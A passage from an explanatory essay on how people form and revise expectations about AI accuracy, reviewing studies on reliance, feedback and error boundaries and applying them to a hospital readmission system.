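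Dreyfuss and Raux studied inferences within one field, but users of a general-purpose language model also have to guess what its answer in one field implies about its answers in another. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, call the rule people use to make these guesses the "human generalization function". It gives a person's belief that a model will answer question *x* correctly after she has seen how it answered question *x′*.

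Vafa and colleagues collected 18,972 judgements on questions from 79 tasks, which ranged from law and chemistry to logic puzzles. Each participant estimated the chance that an unnamed language model would answer a question correctly, saw the model's answer to a different question, and then revised or kept the estimate. For most random pairs of questions, participants kept their estimate. The researchers therefore used an algorithm to choose pairs that were likely to change people's estimates, so the collection contains far more of these pairs than a user would encounter by chance.

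When people revised their estimates, they followed regular patterns. Given one pair that had changed beliefs and one that hadn't, BERT, a small language model trained on the judgements, could tell which was which about 81% of the time, compared with 60% for a method that used only whether the first answer was right. BERT also predicted that a wrong answer would change beliefs more often than a right one (46% against 32% of the time). In one example, a right answer to a basic question about colours barely raised confidence in a model's chemistry, while a wrong answer lowered it. The ability model would predict the same.

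Vafa and colleagues also make a formal point about choosing between models. If the questions are fixed in advance, a model that gets everything right that its rival does, and more besides, can't score lower. But people choose which questions to give a model, and they choose differently for different models. Suppose model A can do only arithmetic, while model B can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not the simpler single-variable kind. A user sees A's limits and gives it only arithmetic. She sees B solve advanced problems, assumes it can do all maths, and gives it everything. With 100 questions of each type:

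| | Questions given to it | Right | Wrong | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 100 | 100 | 0 | 100% |
| Model B | 300 | 200 | 100 | 67% |

The better model now has the worse record. B gives the user 100 more right answers and 100 more wrong ones, so choosing B leaves her worse off only if a wrong answer costs more than a right one earns. At the assembly-line game's rates of 4 cents earned for a right answer and 16 cents lost for a wrong one, she would gain $4 and lose $16. Vafa and colleagues prove that a reversal like this is possible for any such pair of models (provided neither gets everything right or everything wrong), but not that it is likely.

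To see whether it happens with real models, they scored eight of them on how well people's beliefs matched the answers. The score gives credit for belief in right answers and for doubt about wrong ones, with a weight on the wrong ones that rises with the stakes. Each weight corresponds to how sure a user would have to be before relying on the model. Three of the eight are enough to show the pattern:

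| Required confidence | 50% | 90% | 95% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca (7 billion parameters) | 0.466 | 0.397 | 0.393 | 0.392 |
| Llama-2 (70 billion parameters) | 0.512 | 0.393 | 0.384 | 0.381 |
| GPT-4 | 0.569 | 0.408 | 0.386 | 0.379 |

GPT-4, the most capable of the eight models, scored best at 50% and 90% but worst at 99%. Vafa and colleagues conclude that larger models can give people false confidence when mistakes have serious consequences.

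That conclusion rests on a small difference. At 99%, GPT-4 was only 0.013 behind Alpaca, the highest scorer, in a calculation based on 500 sampled pairs of questions, and the published table gives no margins of error. The beliefs used in the calculation were BERT's predictions of what people would believe after seeing a single answer, and nobody in the study chose tasks for GPT-4.

The score is also an odd measure of high-stakes use. At the strictest setting, a wrong answer has 99 times the weight of a right one, so the score is close to the average doubt about wrong answers. The predicted belief in wrong answers averages a little over 60% for both GPT-4 and Alpaca. That belief lowers the score, even though a user who insisted on 99% certainty would not rely on an answer she thought 60% likely to be right. The formal point and the findings about how people generalise do not depend on this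 result. The comparison of GPT-4 with smaller models from 2023 is weak evidence about models in use now.

### An experiment in which easy errors did no special harm

If people project human ideas of difficulty onto an AI, one that fails on simple tasks should lose more users than one that fails on hard tasks. Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, tested this with 577 American adults and a tool that draws diagrams from written instructions. Participants watched it attempt ten diagrams, from a simple row of three boxes to larger ones with forks. The experimenters made it fail on one, three or five of them, either the simplest or the most complex.

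Participants then said how much they would pay to use the tool on a series of new diagrams, each worth 50 cents if the tool succeeded. The computer drew a random price, and anyone who had bid at least that much paid the price and used the tool. Under this rule, people do best by bidding what they think a try is worth, so the bids measure reliance with real money at stake.

| What participants had seen | Average bid |
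|---|---|
| One error | 27 cents |
| Three errors | 24 cents |
| Five errors | 21 cents |
| Errors on simple diagrams | 23 cents |
| Errors on complex diagrams | 25 cents |

More errors lowered the bids, as expected. Bids differed by about 1 cent between diagram types after adjustment for other factors, which was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.16).

This counts against a large effect of projection on reliance, but it doesn't exclude a modest one. The standard error was about 1 cent, so the true difference could be zero or as much as 3 cents, which is about how much two extra errors lowered bids. Anthis and colleagues had designed the study to detect differences of about 5 cents. On a questionnaire, errors on simple diagrams did lower participants' expectations of how useful AI would be significantly more than errors on complex ones. In an exploratory analysis, people who rarely or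 never read or watched anything about AI also bid less after five errors on simple diagrams than after five on complex ones.

An average bid can also hide what participants learned. Someone who concludes that the tool fails on simple diagrams and succeeds on complex ones should bid less for the simple ones and more for the complex ones, but her average may be the same as that of someone who noticed the opposite pattern. The result is therefore compatible with users who first expected the tool to perform as a person would and then revised that expectation. They had a good opportunity to revise it, because they saw ten examples sorted by difficulty and a summary at the end, whereas participants in Dreyfuss and Raux's maths experiment saw a single result.

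Anthis and colleagues suggest separating alignment, which is how well the AI's frontier matches what the user expected, from clarity, which is how certain the user is about where the frontier lies. A calculator's abilities are very unlike a person's, since it excels at arithmetic and can't hold a conversation, but people expect this and rely on it without hesitation. An AI that surprises people at first can become clear to them if its errors follow a pattern that is easy to notice. In the diagram experiment, both patterns of error were about equally noticeable, which may be why they had similar effects. Anthis and colleagues haven't yet tested this explanation, but they propose an experiment in which some errors depend on an inconspicuous feature, such as unusual characters in the labels.

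Anyone introducing an AI needs to treat doctors with wrong expectations differently depending on how sure they are. A doctor who is unsure may only need a few examples, while one who is certain may see no reason to look for any.

### Whether AI success now tracks human difficulty

Projection is harmful only where what people find difficult is a poor guide to what the AI gets wrong. The ChatGPT results are from 2023 and models have improved a great deal since, so the more recent evidence matters here.

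*Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (2025) ranked questions by how often language models got them wrong and compared this ranking with human measures of difficulty. For most sets of questions, there was little or no positive correlation. The correlation was weak but positive for ARC and mostly absent or negative for MMLU-Pro. *Autoscoring Anticlimax* (2026), which pools results on language models that mark pupils' short answers, similarly found that how well human markers agreed on a question did not reliably predict how well a model agreed with them. Human markers tend to disagree when a question is ambiguous, whereas the models often had trouble with children's spelling.

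On Dutch word puzzles, by contrast, most models did better on the puzzles that people found easier. *The Shared Word* (2026) groups the puzzles by how many of three human judgements were correct. One mid-sized model, Aya Expanse 32B, solved 18% of the puzzles where all three judgements were wrong and 47% of those where all three were right. Someone who expected these models to struggle where people struggle would have been roughly right. But GPT-5.6 Sol, a much stronger model from 2026, solved 72.5% of the 43 puzzles where all three judgements were wrong. When a puzzle is hard for people, a model like that is no longer probably wrong, even if some correlation remains.

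The assumption that an AI has one overall level of ability is also doubtful. *LLM Jaggedness Unlocks Scientific Creativity* (2026) lists forms of jaggedness including larger models that do worse on some benchmarks and models whose accuracy falls when they spend more computation on a question.

For some tasks, how hard a case is for people is a fair guide to whether the AI will get it wrong, but for others it is useless. A hospital can't look up a general figure, so it has to compare human difficulty with the AI's errors on its own cases.

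### How to elicit expectations before deployment

The experiments above suggest a procedure that a hospital, or any other organisation, could run before users see the AI at work:

1. **Collect past cases with known outcomes.** Run the AI on them, and have colleagues decide the same cases unaided. Sort the cases into groups by features that users can see. The colleagues' error rate in each group is its human difficulty. Don't ask a language model to estimate this instead. In *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (2025), more than 20 models judged difficulty for students poorly, and tended to agree with one another rather than with the human data.
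2. **Describe the AI as users will meet it**, with the same name and wording, since the presentation may affect what they expect. Don't show any results yet.
3. **Ask about individual cases.** Each user decides about ten cases and then gives the chance, from 0 to 100%, that the AI is right about each. Put the same question about "a randomly chosen colleague" to a separate group, so that neither group is prompted to compare the two.
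4. **Ask for patterns and for certainty.** An open question such as "Which patients do you expect it to get wrong?" may bring up features that nobody thought of when sorting the cases. Then ask how many of 20 patients in each group the AI would get right, and for the lowest and highest numbers that would not surprise them. A wide range means low clarity.
5. **Show one result and ask again about a different case.** Some users should see a failure on a case that people find easy, others a failure on a hard one, and others a success. The revisions show how far a single early mistake is likely to spread.
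6. **Ask for a decision as well.** Have users say whether they would accept the AI's advice or work through the case. The diagram experiment found a difference in stated expectations without a clear one in bids, so beliefs alone may not predict what people do.

It helps to use different people for the predictions and for any later trial of the AI, because making predictions may change how someone uses it. In *Cognitive offloading and the speedup illusion in human-AI interaction* (2026), one group predicted how long tasks would take with and without AI, and another group did the tasks. The first group expected AI to save 68.5 seconds on average, but it saved about 26 seconds on difficult tasks and made no detectable difference on easy ones.

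How to score the answers belongs with testing users' mental models later on. For a first look, averages by group are enough. Suppose the readmission system makes some errors everywhere and many on young patients with low blood pressure, and the survey gives these (invented) results:

| Patients | Colleagues right, unaided | Doctors expect the system to be right | System actually right |
|---|---|---|---|
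| Young, normal blood pressure | 90% | 94% | 97% |
| Young, low blood pressure | 85% | 91% | 40% |
| Old, few illnesses | 80% | 88% | 95% |
| Old, many illnesses | 60% | 72% | 93% |

The doctors' expectations follow the order of the first column, not the last, as projection would produce. They are badly wrong about two groups, but only one error matters much. A doctor of average skill who compares the system's expected accuracy with her own would accept its advice for all four groups. This is the right choice for old patients with many illnesses, even though she underestimates the system's accuracy by 21 points. But for young patients with low blood pressure, she would accept advice that is right 40% of the time when her own judgment is right 85% of the time. If there is time to teach her only one thing about the system, it should be how inaccurate it is for these young patients.

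## Let users learn from outcomes

If nobody tells the doctor that the system makes errors on young patients with low blood pressure, she may still find out, because some of them will return to hospital after the system predicted that they wouldn't. Each return is a chance to correct her mental model of the system. But such errors may be rare, she hears about them late, and her own decisions can hide them.

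### How one player found the rule

The assembly-line game is close to ideal for learning from outcomes, because players see a result after every choice. Bansal and colleagues measured progress by regret, the difference between what the best choice would have earned in a round and what the player earned. Average regret shrank as the game went on. It was larger in rounds where Marvin was wrong, which is unsurprising because accepting a wrong label costs four times as much as a needless override.

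A smooth decline in the average can hide sudden jumps by individual players, so it helps to look at one of them. Bansal and colleagues traced the choices of a worker whose Marvin failed on every small circle. She could see three features of each object, and colour turned out to be irrelevant. She learned in stages:

1. After losing money on a small red circle, she began to override Marvin on small red circles.
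2. She kept accepting Marvin's labels for small *blue* circles and lost money on several of them before she began to override those as well.
3. She then accepted a wrong label for a small red circle, the kind she had learned about first.
4. From then on, she overrode Marvin on small circles of any colour and made the best choice every time.

Most of her wrong decisions came before round 45. Bansal and colleagues inferred her thoughts at each stage from her clicks. The third stage, for example, might have been a lapse of attention, or she might have dropped the red rule when she adopted the blue one.

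Her first rule was over-fitted, meaning that it left out some of the cases Marvin gets wrong. If she had overridden every small object, her rule would have been over-generalised, meaning that it included cases Marvin gets right. The rule "Override everything small and red" has both faults, because it leaves out the small blue circles and needlessly includes the small red squares.

Outcomes help players correct an over-fitted rule more readily than an over-generalised one. A player with an over-fitted rule accepts wrong labels and loses 16 cents each time, which is easy to notice. A player with an over-generalised rule presses "Compute" and earns nothing, just as she would if Marvin had been wrong. To discover her mistake, she has to compare the computed label with Marvin's. In many jobs, people couldn't make this comparison.

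### When a decision hides the outcome

Lu and Yin (2021), in *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited*, give the example of a college that turns down an applicant and so never sees how the applicant would have done. Lenders have the same problem. Suppose an AI recommends granting or refusing each loan:

| AI's advice | Lender's decision | Does the lender find out whether the advice was right? |
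|---|---|---|
| Grant | Grants | Yes, from the repayments |
| Grant | Refuses | No |
| Refuse | Refuses | No |
| Refuse | Grants | Yes, from the repayments |

A lender finds out whether a borrower repays only if she makes the loan. If she wrongly distrusts the AI's advice to lend to restaurants, she will refuse them all and never see the good loans she missed, whereas if she wrongly trusts it, she will eventually learn from the unpaid loans. When the AI advises her to refuse, wrong trust can last because she never sees whether the applicants would have repaid, but if she overrides the advice, she finds out whether she was right to.

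Early bad luck can therefore have a permanent effect. Suppose the advice to lend to restaurants is right 90% of the time, and a lender gives up on it if either of the first two loans fails. She has a 1 − 0.9², or 19%, chance of giving up, and after that she sees no more outcomes that could change her mind. If she waits for five loans and gives up only after two or more failures, the chance falls to 8%. Waiting would lose her more money if the advice were bad. If it were right only half the time, she would have a 19% chance of still following it after five loans, but she would keep seeing outcomes and could still change her mind.

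The doctor has a milder version of the lender's problem. She sees what happens to the patients she enrols, but she can't easily tell what would have happened if she hadn't enrolled them. If she distrusts the system's predictions that certain patients will be fine and enrols them to be safe, their good health will seem to prove her right, even if they would have been fine anyway.

### How long rare errors take to learn

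Even a user who sees every outcome may wait a long time for one that reveals a weak spot in the system. Suppose 5% of the doctor's patients are young with low blood pressure, and the system is wrong about half of them. These errors occur in 0.05 × 0.5 = 2.5% of cases, or one per 40 patients on average. She has a 36% chance (0.975⁴⁰) of seeing no such error among her first 40 patients. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one, she needs 119 patients, which takes about 12 weeks if she discharges ten a week.

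One error doesn't reveal a pattern either. The patient was young and had low blood pressure, but his diagnosis, ward or day of discharge might also seem to explain the error. The worker in the game needed several errors to distinguish the effect of colour from that of size and shape. If Marvin erred on a fifth of the objects, she had seen about nine errors by round 45. The doctor would need 360 patients, or more than eight months, to see as many.

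The pattern is harder to find if the system also makes occasional errors elsewhere. Suppose it is wrong about 5% of all other patients. They make up 95% of the total, so these errors occur in 4.75% of all cases, and about two out of three errors now come from outside the weak spot. A doctor who looks only at the errors will mostly see patients who are older or have normal blood pressure. She has to compare error rates, which means also remembering the patients the system got right.

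Delay adds to the problem. If she learns of an error after 30 days, she will have discharged about 43 more patients, and on average the system will have made the same kind of error with one of them. By then she may not remember the case well enough to learn from it. Even with immediate outcomes, some participants in Dreyfuss and Raux's delegation experiment still chose the AI for the wrong problems after 60 choices.

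### Assistants that are always wrong

Unlike the doctor, who learns some outcomes, people who ask a chatbot for advice may learn none. They might hope to recognise a bad adviser from the quality of its arguments instead. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested this in four experiments, reported in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*

Participants first answered 30 two-choice questions about physics, probability, logic and facts, and rated their confidence in each answer. The questions were hard, and in the first two experiments people got 49% of them right. They then discussed five of the questions with an adviser, in these experiments the language model GPT-4.5, which was secretly instructed to argue for a particular answer. On the first four questions it argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never. On the fifth it always disagreed with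 the participant, and Jones and colleagues recorded whether the participant switched to its answer.

In the first experiment, 123 students learned the correct answer after each conversation. In the second, 128 students didn't.

| Adviser's record on the first four questions | Switched on the fifth, with feedback | Switched on the fifth, without feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Always right | 95% | 90% |
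| Right half the time | 80% | 88% |
| Always wrong | 61% | 89% |

Without feedback, participants followed an adviser that had been wrong on all four previous questions as readily as one that had been right on all four. Feedback helped somewhat, but most participants still followed the always-wrong adviser on the fifth question, partly because they had been unsure of the answer. On the fourth question, where they had felt confident, only 35% of those who disagreed with the always-wrong adviser followed it.

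Those two experiments took place at different times, so their participants may have differed. The third experiment randomly assigned 420 students to feedback or no feedback. It was also a harder test for the adviser, because the fifth question was now the one the participant had answered correctly with the most confidence, 95% on average, and the adviser argued for the wrong answer. Some participants saw a one-line hint instead of having a conversation.

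| | Switched to the wrong answer, with feedback | Switched to the wrong answer, without feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation, adviser had always been right | 67% | 38% |
| Conversation, adviser had always been wrong | 21% | 48% |
| Hint, adviser had always been right | 25% | 19% |
| Hint, adviser had always been wrong | 6% | 16% |

The adviser's record again made a difference only with feedback. (The gap between 38% and 48% was not statistically significant.) The record also mattered for bare hints, so people may have learned how far to rely on the answers, as they would with any instrument, rather than come to trust a conversation partner.

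Participants without feedback could partly tell good arguments from bad ones. When they disagreed with the adviser on one of the first four questions, it persuaded them 81% of the time when it was right and 48% when it was wrong. Yet resisting a wrong argument on one question didn't make them more sceptical on the next. Their opinions of the adviser also changed more than their behaviour. In the second experiment, students rated the always-wrong adviser as more often incorrect than the always-right one (4.0 against 3.0 on a seven-point scale), but then followed both about equally.

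Jones and colleagues found that trust started high and that feedback mainly reduced it when the adviser was wrong. They had expected trust to start low and grow as the adviser proved reliable. A good record may still increase trust a little. In the fourth experiment, which used GPT-5 and gave everyone feedback, the planned comparison showed no significant rise in persuasion between the first question and the last, but it was flawed because the adviser was right more often at the start. A fairer comparison, which Jones and colleagues added afterwards, showed a rise from 74% to 90%.

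People learned a general level of trust from feedback here. The third experiment shows the risk in this. After four correct answers, the adviser gave a wrong one, and two thirds of participants abandoned a correct answer they had been nearly certain of. Participants without feedback did so less often. Nothing in the first four questions hinted at where the adviser would fail, so nobody could have learned an error boundary. But a doctor who has seen an AI make no errors on her first 40 patients is in much the same position with the forty-first.

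The percentages don't carry over to ordinary use, because real assistants rarely defend a wrong answer on purpose and each participant had only five conversations. The difference between people who got feedback and those who didn't should hold more widely, since it appeared twice, the second time with random assignment.

### 160 rounds without feedback

Five conversations may be too few for people to notice much without feedback. In *Learning from an Unknown DGP*, Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026) had 377 people each complete 160 rounds of a task. (DGP means data-generating process, which here is how the AI arrives at its advice.) In each round, participants saw a photograph of a face and estimated the probability that the person was over 21. An "AI Assistant" then classified the person as more likely over or under 21, and participants could revise their estimate. They never learned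 anyone's true age during the task.

If an estimate above 50% counts as the answer "over 21", participants were right 61.8% of the time before the advice and 66.2% after it, while the AI was right 76.3% of the time. The AI was more accurate than the final answers of 91% of participants, so most people would have done better by accepting every recommendation. Neither their accuracy nor their use of the advice showed a clear trend over the rounds. Participants differed from one another, but on average there was no sign that practice alone taught them when to accept the advice.

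The size of their revisions is also interesting:

| Situation | Average change towards the AI's advice |
|---|---|
| Nearly sure, AI agrees | about 1 point |
| Leaning slightly the other way | about 8 points |
| Nearly sure the person is under 21, AI says over | 29 points |
| Nearly sure the person is over 21, AI says under | 20 points |

Participants changed their estimates most when the AI contradicted a firm belief. Among those who were nearly sure that someone was under 21, the average estimated chance that the person was 21 or older rose from 2.5% to 31.8%. The contradiction made them less certain, but on average they still thought the person was probably under 21.

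Half the participants were told at the start that the AI was right about 76% of the time. Their final accuracy was no better than the other participants', and at the end they estimated the AI's accuracy at 68%, compared with 67% in the uninformed group. Kovach and colleagues didn't include a group that saw people's true ages, so the experiment doesn't show how much feedback would have helped. People also have few ways to check their own age estimates, whereas on a logic question they might notice a contradiction. The AI was an image model published in 2018, but the finding is about how people use advice they can't verify.

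### Agreement as a substitute for outcomes

People who get no feedback can still judge an AI by how often it agrees with them. Lu and Yin had 301 people predict whether participants in real speed-dating events wanted to see their partners again. For each event they made a prediction, saw an AI's prediction and gave a final answer. The first 20 events were ones that people tend to feel sure about. Most people were right about 14 of these and wrong about 6.

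Lu and Yin created three AIs that were each right about 14 of the 20 events but differed in which ones:

| AI | Agreed with the majority | Right where the majority was right (14 events) | Right where the majority was wrong (6 events) |
|---|---|---|---|
| High agreement | 20 of 20 | 14 | 0 |
| Medium agreement | 14 of 20 | 11 | 3 |
| Low agreement | 8 of 20 | 8 | 6 |

In the next ten events, which were harder, all three AIs made identical predictions. People who had worked with the high-agreement AI followed it more often than those who had worked with the low-agreement one, both when it was right and when it was wrong. They also thought it was more accurate, though the two AIs were equally accurate.

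They trusted the AI that could help them least. The majority was wrong about six of the first 20 events, and the high-agreement AI made the same six mistakes, so someone who shared the majority's views would have gained nothing from it. The low-agreement AI was right about all six. If that person had known to follow it on only those events, they could have been right about all 20.

Agreement isn't always a bad guide. If a person is right with probability *a* and the AI with probability *p*, and they make their errors independently on a yes-or-no question, they will agree with probability

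*ap* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *p*)

A person who is right 90% of the time will agree with a 90% accurate AI in 82% of cases and with a 60% accurate one in 58%, so she can tell them apart fairly soon. If she is right 70% of the time, the figures are 66% and 54%, and if she is only guessing, both are 50%. Agreement is therefore most useful for judging the AI when she has the least need of its help. If she and the AI tend to make the same errors, these figures no longer hold, and the AI seems most reliable in the cases they both get wrong. This could easily happen to a doctor using a system trained on the past decisions of doctors with the same habits.

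In a second experiment with 466 people, Lu and Yin told participants the AI's overall accuracy on the first 20 events, which was either 50% or 80%. Participants then relied more on the more accurate AI, and the earlier level of agreement no longer had a significant effect. The accuracy figure therefore counteracted the misleading impression. But participants could not tell from this figure which six events to leave to the AI, and they may have stopped using any useful information the disagreements contained.

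A third experiment, with 402 people, varied how confident participants were when they agreed or disagreed with the AI. Confident disagreements reduced reliance on the AI only when participants' agreements had also been confident. Lu and Yin suggest that people treat a confident disagreement as an obvious mistake by the AI. A user who is often confidently wrong would then mistakenly believe that a good system makes many obvious errors.

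### Runs of success and a visible error

Users who see outcomes have to decide what a run of them means. In *Hot Hands or Cold Bots?* (Herold, Lambrecht and Wengström, 2025), 900 people each looked at 24 sequences of eight outcomes, each a success or a failure, and said for each sequence whether they would count on the next outcome being a success. All participants saw the same sequences, but some believed they came from an AI's stock-market predictions, others from a person's predictions, and others from dice.

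This let Herold and colleagues compare sequences that differed in only one respect. For example, 1 0 1 0 1 1 1 1 and 1 1 1 1 0 1 0 1 both contain six successes, but only the first ends with a streak. A higher share of successes raised people's expectations most for a human forecaster, less for the AI, and least for dice. People strongly expected streaks in dice rolls to reverse. They reacted to streaks by the AI and by the human in about the same way.

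People thus seem to read an AI's record partly as a sign of skill. That is reasonable, but a sequence of right and wrong answers doesn't show the doctor which kinds of patients the AI gets wrong, which is what she most needs to know. If both failures in a sequence involved young patients with low blood pressure, their order doesn't matter. A running score on the screen would show her a streak but not what the failures had in common.

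People can also give too much weight to a single visible error. In 2015, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey introduced the term "algorithm aversion" for people's tendency to avoid an algorithm after seeing it err, even when it is more accurate than a human forecaster. Some loss of trust after an error is justified, but it is a mistake to ignore how often people would err without the AI. However foolish the error looked, a person who is right 75% of the time and stops using an AI that is right 90% of the time loses 15 percentage points of accuracy.

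A more recent result suggests that people lose some trust in an AI that makes mistakes but don't reject it outright. In the fourth experiment by Jones and colleagues, GPT-5 persuaded 90% of participants on the final question when all its earlier answers had been right, and 55% when half had been. Human advisers with the same records persuaded 51% and 45%. Errors reduced trust in the AI much more than trust in the humans, but trust in the AI started higher, and people still followed it at least as often.

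### Early and late errors

It is less clear whether early errors do more damage than later ones. *Towards Human-centered Design of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2024), a survey of user studies, describes a study by Nourani and colleagues in which people who saw a system's strengths first relied on it too much and made significantly more errors. Those who saw its weaknesses first made fewer errors because they relied more on themselves, but they underestimated the system. *Don't Explain without Verifying Veracity* (2020) cites a study in which the order of right and wrong outputs affected people's mental models more than explanations did.

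*When Algorithms Err* also reports two experiments in which the effect of a large error depended on whether it came early or late, and on how people used the algorithm in their decisions. According to Indiana University's *Reducing Polarization through Generative AI*, which summarizes research by Antino Kim, users lose more trust after early errors and are fairly forgiving of later ones. But when Kahr, Rooks and colleagues (2024) had 208 people judge 14 legal cases with an AI's advice, trust fell significantly after both early and late errors.

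Part of the disagreement may come from when researchers measure trust. An early error has longer to influence decisions, but a late one is fresher in people's minds when they fill in a questionnaire at the end.

There is also a rational reason for early errors to matter more. Suppose a doctor initially expects the system to be right 80% of the time, about as firmly as if she had seen four correct predictions and one wrong one. If its first prediction is wrong, her tally becomes four out of six and her estimate drops to 67%. If the error comes after 20 correct predictions, her estimate only falls from 96% to 92%.

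If the user saw every outcome, 20 successes and one error would bring her estimate of the system's accuracy to 92% in any order. But if she is right 75% of the time on her own, an early error lowers her estimate below her own accuracy, and she begins to override the system. If overriding also hides the outcomes, she never sees the 20 successes, so her first impression can last even if she weighs every piece of evidence correctly.

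This makes it risky to introduce a system through its failures. In *Debugging as an Intervention to Facilitate Appropriate Reliance on AI Systems*, He, Bharos and Gadiraju had people practise finding faults in an AI, hoping this would help them judge its advice. The exercise lowered their reliance on it, possibly because they saw its weaknesses so early. Starting with a string of successes risks making people rely on a system too much, so an early mix of successes and failures seems safest, though none of these studies establishes the best mix.

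### Choosing a feedback schedule

A hospital can choose old cases for its doctors to learn from, instead of making them wait 30 days for the outcomes of new ones. Patients discharged before the outpatient programme existed are especially useful. The programme couldn't have affected their outcomes, so their records show whether each prediction was right. The hospital must leave out patients whose records the developers used to train the system, since it will look more accurate on them than on new patients.

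A doctor could work through 60 of these patients in a few sessions, giving her own answer before seeing the system's and then learning the outcome. If the system makes one error per 40 patients, all on young patients with low blood pressure, she would expect to see one or two errors in an ordinary sample of 60. If a third of the sample is young patients with low blood pressure, she will see about ten. The system will then look worse than it is, scoring 83% in the practice sessions against 97.5% on the ward if it is right about everyone else, so she also needs to know how rare such patients are on the ward.

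Practice on old cases has to continue as feedback on new ones, and this involves several choices:

- **Which cases to follow up.** Include a random sample of overridden recommendations. Suppose she overrides the system on five old patients with many illnesses each week, and a colleague looks up the outcome for one of them. In the earlier example, the system was right about 93% of such patients and doctors were right about 60%. After 12 weeks, the system will have been right about roughly 11 of the 12 patients, where a typical doctor would have been right about 7. Where enrolment has blurred the outcome, the colleague has to judge from the full record or choose another case.
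- **When to report.** Report as soon as the outcome is known, and show the patient's features, the system's prediction and the doctor's decision again, because she will have forgotten them.
- **How to group the results.** Put similar patients together, with successes next to errors. If the system displays a confidence score, include that too, so that she can learn how far to correct it.
- **How to begin.** Mix successes and errors in the first session, and don't let anyone settle on a rule after two or three cases.

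The hospital should also compare the doctors' decisions with the outcomes every few weeks. Asking the doctors whether they find the system reliable isn't enough, since the students in the second experiment by Jones and colleagues rated the always-wrong adviser lower and followed it anyway. Some patterns point to a particular fault in the feedback:

| Pattern in the records | Likely problem | What to change |
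|---|---|---|
| Decisions don't change over many weeks, though the system keeps making the same error | Outcomes arrive too late, or the errors are too rare to notice | Add practice on past cases from the weak spot |
| Doctors keep overriding a group of patients for whom the system is usually right | They never see what the overridden advice would have achieved | Follow up more overridden cases in that group |
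| After one error, acceptance falls for every kind of patient | Doctors are learning a general level of trust | Show the error beside similar and dissimilar patients |
| Doctors override the system on young men with low blood pressure but accept its advice on young women | Their rule is over-fitted | Show errors that differ in the irrelevant feature |
| Acceptance rises after a run of successes, including in the weak spot | Doctors are reading the run as a sign of skill | Replace the running score with results for each group |

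## Choose an AI whose errors people can learn

If the readmission system's errors are scattered evenly among the doctor's patients, there is no pattern for her to learn, and no amount of practice with feedback on past cases will show her where to override it. A hospital choosing between systems should therefore consider where each one makes errors as well as how many.

The assembly-line game shows how much this can matter. Suppose there are five versions of Marvin, all of which mislabel 20 objects in every 100. In each version 20 of the objects are blue squares, but the versions differ in how many of their errors fall on blue squares. A player who knows the pattern overrides Marvin on the blue squares and accepts everything else, gaining 4 cents for each right label and losing 16 for each wrong one. (The split of errors is invented.)

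| Blue squares mislabelled, out of 20 | Other objects mislabelled, out of 80 | Player's earnings |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0 | $3.20 |
| 16 | 4 | $2.40 |
| 12 | 8 | $1.60 |
| 8 | 12 | $0.80 |
| 4 | 16 | $0.00 |

All five versions are 80% accurate, yet the first is worth $3.20 to this player and the last is worth nothing. These amounts are the most she could earn, because she already knows the pattern. A real player has to discover it first, and some patterns are harder to discover than others.

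### Three properties that affect learning

Bansal and colleagues measured parsimony by writing the error boundary as a rule and counting its parts. A single condition such as "red" is a literal. Literals joined by "and" form a conjunction, and "or" can join several conjunctions. "Red and square" is one conjunction with two literals. "Red and square, or small and circle" has two conjunctions and is less parsimonious.

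They described stochasticity with two numbers, the chance of an error on objects outside the rule and the chance on objects inside it. A clean boundary is (0, 1), where Marvin is never wrong outside the rule and always wrong inside it. If the readmission system got 10% of young patients with low blood pressure right and made no errors elsewhere, its boundary would be (0, 0.9). Both boundaries are one-sided because all the errors fall inside the rule. A two-sided boundary also has errors outside it.

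An AI's errors can be irregular for several reasons. The AI may have learned a simple general pattern that gets a few unusual cases wrong, or it may use a feature that the person can't see. The outcome may also be partly unpredictable, as when a healthy patient falls down the stairs a week after going home. A hospital can show its doctors the missing feature, but it can't make accidents like this predictable.

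Dimensionality is the number of features that describe each case. It belongs to the task rather than to the AI, but it affects how many rules a person might have to consider. If every feature has two possible values, the numbers grow like this:

| Visible features | Possible rules with one conjunction of two literals | Possible pairs of such conjunctions |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 12 | 66 |
| 5 | 40 | 780 |
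| 10 | 180 | 16,110 |

(A few of the pairs reduce to something simpler. If every object is a square or a circle, "red and square, or red and circle" just means "red".)

### What players managed to learn

Removing the lowest-scoring quarter left about 19 of the 25 players in each condition. These players earned less when the rule had two conjunctions rather than one, each with two literals. Their scores also generally fell as the number of visible features rose.

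For stochasticity, Bansal and colleagues compared four boundaries. The two middle columns below follow from the game's payoffs:

| Chance of error (outside, inside) | Average result of accepting outside the rule | Average result of accepting inside the rule | Workers choosing the best action |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 1) | +4 cents | −16 cents | Rose over time to 100% |
| (0, 0.85) | +4 cents | −13 cents | Rose over time to 100% |
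| (0, 0.7) | +4 cents | −10 cents | Rose over time to 100% |
| (0.15, 0.85) | +1 cent | −13 cents | Stayed close to 50% |

Players coped with one-sided errors, but with some difficulty. In many rounds of the (0, 0.7) condition, fewer than half of the players trusted Marvin when it was right. Some of the objects in those rounds may have been inside the rule, where Marvin was right by luck and overriding was still the best choice. Players hardly improved with two-sided errors. Similarly, Bansal found that scores fell much more with two-sided errors than with one-sided ones.

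The players had less reason to learn the two-sided boundary, so this result doesn't show that people can't learn one. Outside the rule, accepting Marvin's label earned an average of 1 cent, compared with 4 cents in the other conditions. A player who pressed "Compute" every time gave up very little and avoided an occasional loss of 16 cents.

The evidence she needed was also much harder to get. Accepting is worthwhile only if Marvin is right more than 80% of the time. With a clean boundary, 14 right labels in a row outside the rule are fairly convincing, because an AI that was right exactly 80% of the time would produce such a run only about 4% of the time. With the two-sided boundary, Marvin was right 85% of the time outside the rule, so a player would need to see about 200 such objects before the difference between 85% and 80% was twice its standard error.

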